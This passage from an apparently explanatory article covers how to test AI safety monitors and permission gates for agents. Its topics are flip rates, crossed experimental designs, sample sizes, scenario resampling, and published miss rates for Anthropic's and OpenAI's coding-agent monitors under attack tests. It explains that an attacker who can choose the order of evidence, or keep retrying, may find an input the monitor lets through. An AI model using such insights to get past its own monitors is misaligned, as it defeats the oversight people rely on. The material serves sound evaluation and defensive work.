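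Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect of four coded rules on an airline agent in the same benchmark. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. The rules checked each call against the current records before it could change the database. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with new seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, a user gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the rules and in at most one of 16 without them, because the rules relied on the database rather than on what the user said.

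These results measure the agent's success, and part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each rejection. The rules also add little where tools already enforce the policy, as in the benchmark's retail section, where similar rules produced no improvement.

A coded rule can also be consistently wrong. In an audit of the rejections, the rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The rule on baggage blocked 42 calls, 40 of them by mistake. Rerunning that rule would have repeated every mistake, so the researchers could find them only by comparing its decisions with the correct ones.

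The shop can combine both methods. Code can check that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the price and that the request came within 30 days, and only a late request with a claimed fault needs a model or a person. Anthropic's coding agent works in a similar way. Fixed rules let it read files and edit those inside the project, and the monitor checks only the remaining actions. The model would still have to judge whether a leak in the fifth week counts as a fault, but the seed and the layout could no longer affect the checks done in code.

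## What evidence a reliability claim needs

A vendor might tell the shop that its gate is "98% reliable". This could mean that the gate repeats 98% of its verdicts or that it catches 98% of improper refunds, and an evaluator would have to test each claim differently. The table lists five claims people make about monitors, with the evidence that would support each one and a common test that falls short.

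| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Common test that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The result can be reproduced | Another team runs the saved inputs with the recorded model version and settings, and gets the same result within a stated margin | A rerun through a service that returns stored answers |
| Single verdicts are stable | Several runs of each action with identical input and new seeds, compared action by action | Similar totals or average scores across runs |
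| Misses stay below a stated rate | Enough independent unsafe actions, with human labels, of the kind the monitor will judge | Many runs on a few unsafe actions, or overall accuracy on mostly safe ones |
| The stronger monitor is more stable | Both monitors judge the same actions in the same orders with the same number of runs, and the difference exceeds chance | Split rates from different studies |
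| No ordering changes the decision | A test of every possible order, or software that sorts the evidence before the model reads it | A handful of random orders |

An unstable monitor can still give reproducible results, for example if whoever runs it fixes the seed or if its answers are cached. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had nine language-model judges score each chat answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeat scores were exact copies of an earlier response, because the service handling the requests had cached it. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not logged an identifier for every response.

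A claim about misses also depends on what the evaluator counts as unsafe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a study that reported a success rate above 80% for attacks on chat models using requests about political activities. The paper argues that the requests did not properly represent behaviour the developer wanted to prevent, so a model that complied had not necessarily failed. Similarly, if a test set for the shop's gate included refunds that the policy allows, some of the recorded misses would be correct decisions.

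### A crossed design

An evaluator can test several of these claims in one experiment with a crossed design. Every monitor judges every action under every combination of several evidence orders and several equivalent policy wordings, with repeated runs of each combination. With 300 unsafe and 300 safe actions, three monitors, four orders, three wordings and three runs of each combination, the experiment requires 64,800 verdicts. At 1.6 cents each, the price of one pass in *Mind the Gap*, it would cost about $1,000.

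Suppose the evaluator records a block as 1 and any other verdict as 0. The variance of one monitor's verdicts is then a sum of separate terms:

variance = A + O + W + AO + AW + OW + AOW + E

A is the variance between actions, which should be large because a useful gate blocks some actions and allows others. O and W are the effects an order or a wording has on all actions alike, such as when putting the policy last makes the gate stricter about everything. The terms with several letters are interactions. If putting the policy last makes the gate stricter about kettles but more lenient about shoes, that difference is part of AO. E is rerun noise, the variance between runs of the same cell. For the shop's original 100 proposals, with one order and one wording, A is 0.140 and E is 0.042, which is half the flip rate of 8.4%.

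An evaluator who runs each combination only once cannot separate rerun noise from the interaction of all the varied factors. Suppose the gate blocks the kettle refund when the policy comes first and allows it when the policy comes last, with one run of each version. The difference may be due to the order, or the gate may block half the time in either order. If the order determines the verdict, five runs of each version will give five blocks with the policy first and none with it last. If the gate blocks half the time regardless of order, they might give three blocks with the policy first and two with it last. Anand ran every combination three times for this reason.

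In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, answering benchmark questions, and changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos or spaces. These changes accounted for up to half the variance in whether a model answered correctly. However, the team ran each model only once on each version of a question, and a rerun might also have changed the result, so they treat their estimate of the prompt's share as an upper limit.

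Repeated runs let an evaluator divide a monitor's flips between chance and order. For one action, let p be the probability of a block under a given order, and p̄ the average of p over all orders. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is half the flip rate between two runs with randomly chosen orders. The first term on the right is half the repeat floor, averaged over the orders, and the second is the part that order causes. In the experiment with 98 proposals, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a flip rate of 3% between orders and a floor of about 1%, so order caused roughly two thirds of its flips. Qwen3.8-27B had a floor of zero, so order caused all of its flips. The estimate for Gemini is rough because its floor is based on a single proposal.

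Reruns only capture the effects of what changes between runs. Bounite and Iklassov point out that developers make some choices once, in the test code. If a developer fixes the evidence order there, every rerun uses that order, and the error bars don't include its effect.

### Which variation matters for the claim

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a crossed design to a related safety task in which three judges decided whether 141 chat responses to risky prompts were safe. Messing estimated that the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall safety rate, and that disagreement between judges about particular responses contributed another 16.7%. Wording contributed under 0.5% on its own, but 12.4% through its different effects on different judges. Rerun noise contributed under 0.5%.

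Rerun noise may still matter in a gate, despite the last figure, because a customer gets a single verdict rather than the average that a benchmark reports. Messing found that the noise was large for individual responses and became small only in the average over all of them. An evaluator can therefore use fewer reruns to estimate the overall rate of blocks, but needs more to test whether single verdicts are stable.

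Averaging reduces only the variation that the evaluator has sampled. With N actions, K orders, V wordings and R runs per cell, the variance of the average verdict is

A/N + O/K + W/V + AO/(NK) + AW/(NV) + OW/(KV) + AOW/(NKV) + E/(NKVR)

If the evaluator uses a single wording, V is 1 and W stays at its full size no matter how many actions the test includes. Messing showed this effect in comparisons of chat answers by computing ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average result over all judges and wordings about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

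Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate the terms in the formula, which the evaluator can then use to find which changes would reduce the standard error most. For the safety task, the formula predicted that three wordings and three judges would halve the standard error at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs per cell raised the cost to 120 times that of the simplest design and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

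The formula assumes that all the wordings are versions of the same question. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Messing left out one of five prompts because it lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. The other four prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including the faulty prompt and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

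An evaluator also has to decide whether the prompt orders and wordings in the test represent a larger set. If the monitor will only ever use one template, the evaluator needs only the results for that template. If a customer or an agent can influence the layout, the tested orders are a sample of those the monitor may receive.

### How many actions and how many runs

If a monitor misses unsafe actions at a rate m, the probability that it catches all of n independent unsafe actions is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 actions, this is 4.9%. An evaluator who sees no misses in 300 unsafe actions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 unsafe actions without a miss.

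A good monitor can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% will miss at least one of 300 unsafe actions 78% of the time. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would have needed about 470 actions to support the 1% claim with that miss included. The evaluator should therefore choose the number of actions in advance rather than add more until the result looks good enough.

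Repeated runs are a poor substitute for new actions, because a monitor that misses an action once will probably miss it again. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same action, the formula for effective votes makes the runs worth about

(actions × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

independent judgments. Ten runs on each of 100 actions with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1,000 / 9.1, or about 110, and even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 111. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) uses the statistical term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting repeated measurements as independent cases. It adds that when a model is deterministic, an identical request only replays the earlier result. The correlation is then 1, and ten runs are worth the same as one.

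An evaluator still needs repeated runs to find unstable verdicts. Suppose the gate gives its less common verdict on an action 5% of the time. The chance of seeing both verdicts is 1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³, or 14%, in three runs and 40% in ten. An evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing both. Three identical verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the gate's verdict on a particular action is stable.

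The best design depends on whether the shop wants to know how often its gate flips or which refunds it flips on. Two runs per action are enough to estimate the overall flip rate, and extra money is usually better spent on more actions. To estimate a flip rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 460 independent actions with two runs each.

A comparison of two monitors' consistency has to use the same actions, and only actions on which one monitor changes its verdict between runs and the other doesn't help show which is more consistent. Suppose each monitor judges 100 actions twice. Only the weaker monitor changes its verdict on seven actions, and only the stronger one does on three. Two equally consistent monitors would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the result hardly supports choosing the stronger one.

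### Resampling by scenario

Many test sets contain groups of similar actions. For *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and built thousands of possible tool calls around them. In one task, a tenant asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The agent needs to change the amount to 1,200, but the test also includes calls that use other amounts, other payments or an attacker's account. The team asked five systems, including the monitor in Claude Code, which calls they would allow.

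The calls in one task are not independent. Most of the systems wrote a policy or program for each task and used it to judge all the task's calls, so a single mistake could produce dozens of wrong verdicts. Sharma and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals by resampling tasks. They drew 97 tasks at random with replacement and calculated the score from all the calls in those tasks. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the scores.

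Claude Code's monitor allowed 30.1% of the unneeded calls, weighted by potential harm, with an interval from 26.1% to 34.4%. Many unneeded calls, such as checking a balance, do no damage, so this figure is not a miss rate for dangerous actions. Even with 3,551 different calls, the test could not reliably rank the other four systems in their standard configurations, because their intervals overlapped.

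*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* shows how little a large number of runs can prove when there are few tasks.

 

The 2026 paper includes 2,705 trajectories of models writing code, but its analysis treated each task, rather than each trajectory, as independent and resampled whole tasks 10,000 times. None of its comparisons between methods was statistically significant.

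Confidence intervals based only on reruns leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Messing re-examined a leaderboard for coding agents whose published intervals reflected only reruns of the same 89 tasks. Of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, four had intervals that did not overlap. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of agent program, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

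Resampling does not help when a test finds no misses, because every resample will also contain none. Suppose the shop's 300 improper refunds are ten variations of each of 30 complaints, and the gate misses none. If the gate always treats variations of a complaint alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

### Average and worst-case orders

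Suppose a monitor judges 100 unsafe actions, seeing the evidence for each in ten different orders, and allows each action in exactly one of them. Its average miss rate is 10%, but every action gets through in some order. The average applies if the order is random. If an attacker can choose the order, the relevant figure is the share of unsafe actions that pass in at least one order, which here is 100%. If the operator's software always uses the same order, the relevant figure is the miss rate in that order.

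The worst-case figure can only rise as an evaluator tests more orders, just as a split rate rises with the number of runs, so a report has to state how many orders were tested. The figure covers only those orders. If a deterministic gate gives the same verdict on an action in ten random orders, up to 26% of all orders could change the verdict, at 95% confidence. If the verdict is the same in 300 random orders, the limit falls to about 1%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one order that works.

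An evaluator who claims that no order changes a decision has to test every order. This is practical for a file with five parts, which has only 120 possible orders, but a file with ten parts has more than 3.6 million. Even a complete test is conclusive only if the gate is deterministic. If software sorts the evidence in a longer file before the gate reads it, the evaluator can make the narrower claim that the sender's order cannot affect the decision. The evaluator can check this by reading and testing the sorting code, without sampling any verdicts.

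### A ready-made test suite

Evaluators can use existing software for some of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that generates altered versions of labelled examples. A person can accept, edit or reject each version. Some alterations, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version of the same answer, should leave the verdict unchanged, while others should reverse it. For agents, the library edits a saved transcript step by step until it shows the agent breaking a rule or complying.

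The team tested four judges on agent transcripts in this way, with 16 transcripts edited to contain a violation and 16 edited to comply.

| Judge | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus tends to miss subtle violations and Gemini tends to flag compliant transcripts, but 16 cases per test provide weak evidence for either tendency. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 11% to 59% for Claude and about 2% to 38% for GPT-4o. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, partly because the model that edited them tended to avoid writing harmful material. Automatically generated test cases for agents therefore still need careful human review.

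The library's "stochastic stability" test measures accuracy over repeated runs rather than consistency between them. It sends the judge identical copies of an example, but the published score is the share of verdicts that match the expected label. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time would score zero. On a set of harmful and harmless chat replies, one judge scored 38%. That figure cannot be the rate of agreement between runs, because two runs of a yes-or-no judge should agree at least half the time on average, even if the judge guesses. An evaluator who uses the library should compare the repeated verdicts with one another as well as with the label.

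Dev and colleagues report that formatting changes lowered the judges' scores more than paraphrases did, although one of their benchmarks showed the reverse. The same confusion affects these results, because the scores compare each verdict with the expected label and so include errors that the judge would have made on the original text. The built-in tests change the material being judged but not the policy or the order of the evidence, so the shop would have to add tests of those.

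### What evaluations report now

Most published evaluations leave out the information needed to assess consistency. Anand examined 227 papers that used language-model judges to compare AI systems. Nearly all named the judge, but only 39% gave its exact version. 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled for the order in which the judge saw the answers. In Anand's own test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The typical improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points, so uncontrolled answer order could produce a difference that large.

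Those papers concern benchmarks, not monitors, but research on agent security seems to have similar gaps. Bounite and Iklassov cite two studies of these gaps. Pathade and colleagues found that most papers in the field report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank defences wrongly. Jia and colleagues found that up to 35% of single-run results on AgentDojo changed on a rerun. Part of this variation comes from the agents. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, agents' single-run scores on software repair varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

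Some developers of monitors repeat their tests. Lin and colleagues ran DreamGuard, their small recurrent network, three times with different seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of its overall scores. These figures help a reader judge whether its lead over other monitors is due to chance, but they don't show how many individual verdicts changed. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one.

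Anthropic publishes more about its monitor for coding agents than many developers do, but its articles give no flip rate for repeated or reordered input. The 17% miss rate in Anthropic's first article is nine of 52 real cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 5.7% miss rate is much more precise because it comes from 1,000 cases, but these were all synthetic attempts to leak data. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate does not correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it does not say so.

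In a later test that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario always agree, there are only 72 independent cases and the limit rises to about 4%. The test measured the whole system, so an attack could fail without the monitor acting, because the agent ignored it.

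In the same test, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent with its own monitor on. Those 42 could come from five scenarios where the attack succeeded nearly every time or from 42 scenarios where it succeeded once each. Engineers could examine five repeated failures one by one, whereas 42 occasional failures would suggest that an attacker only has to keep trying. Anthropic's article breaks the results down by type of task but not by scenario.

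In another of Anthropic's tests, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the monitor before and after Anthropic improved it. On new attacks, the improved version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The old version missed 12% of all the attacks. If that rate held for the new ones, the improved version gained about six catches per 100 attacks and lost about two. Rerunning an unchanged monitor would on average produce as many gains as losses, so chance probably explains no more than two of the six gains.

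The best evidence on how consistently Anthropic's monitor decides comes from outside the company. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical prompts, 4.6% of the monitor's verdicts changed. When they reworded the tasks, 6.9% changed, 2.3 percentage points above that baseline. Some of these changes may come from the agent rather than the monitor, because the test scored the monitor only on calls that Claude Code's own agent had made.

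The other four systems gave the same verdict in both runs 91.2% to 98.1% of the time, and the verdicts that changed affected their scores. The best of the four, Permission Assistant, allowed 8.1% of the unneeded calls by weight in the first run, compared with 9.0% for the next best. On the repeat, its figure fell by 1.9 points, more than twice its 0.9-point lead. A reader who saw only one run could not have made this comparison.

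### What to report

Weng and colleagues' Judge Card already covers some of what a reader needs. A fuller report on a monitor's reliability would include:

- the model version, provider, dates, prompt, policy, temperature and all seeds, including the hash seed
- the number of separate scenarios and actions, how many actions are unsafe, and who chose and labelled them
- the number of runs with identical input, and a check that the service did not return stored answers
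- the repeat floor, separately for safe and unsafe actions
- the orders and wordings tested, with the raw and excess flip rates and the direction of the changes
- misses and false alarms in the order the monitor will use, on average over all tested orders, and in the worst order for each action
- the number of abstentions and unreadable outputs, and how the evaluator counted them
- confidence intervals that treat the scenario as the independent unit
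- every individual verdict, so that other researchers can calculate what the report leaves out
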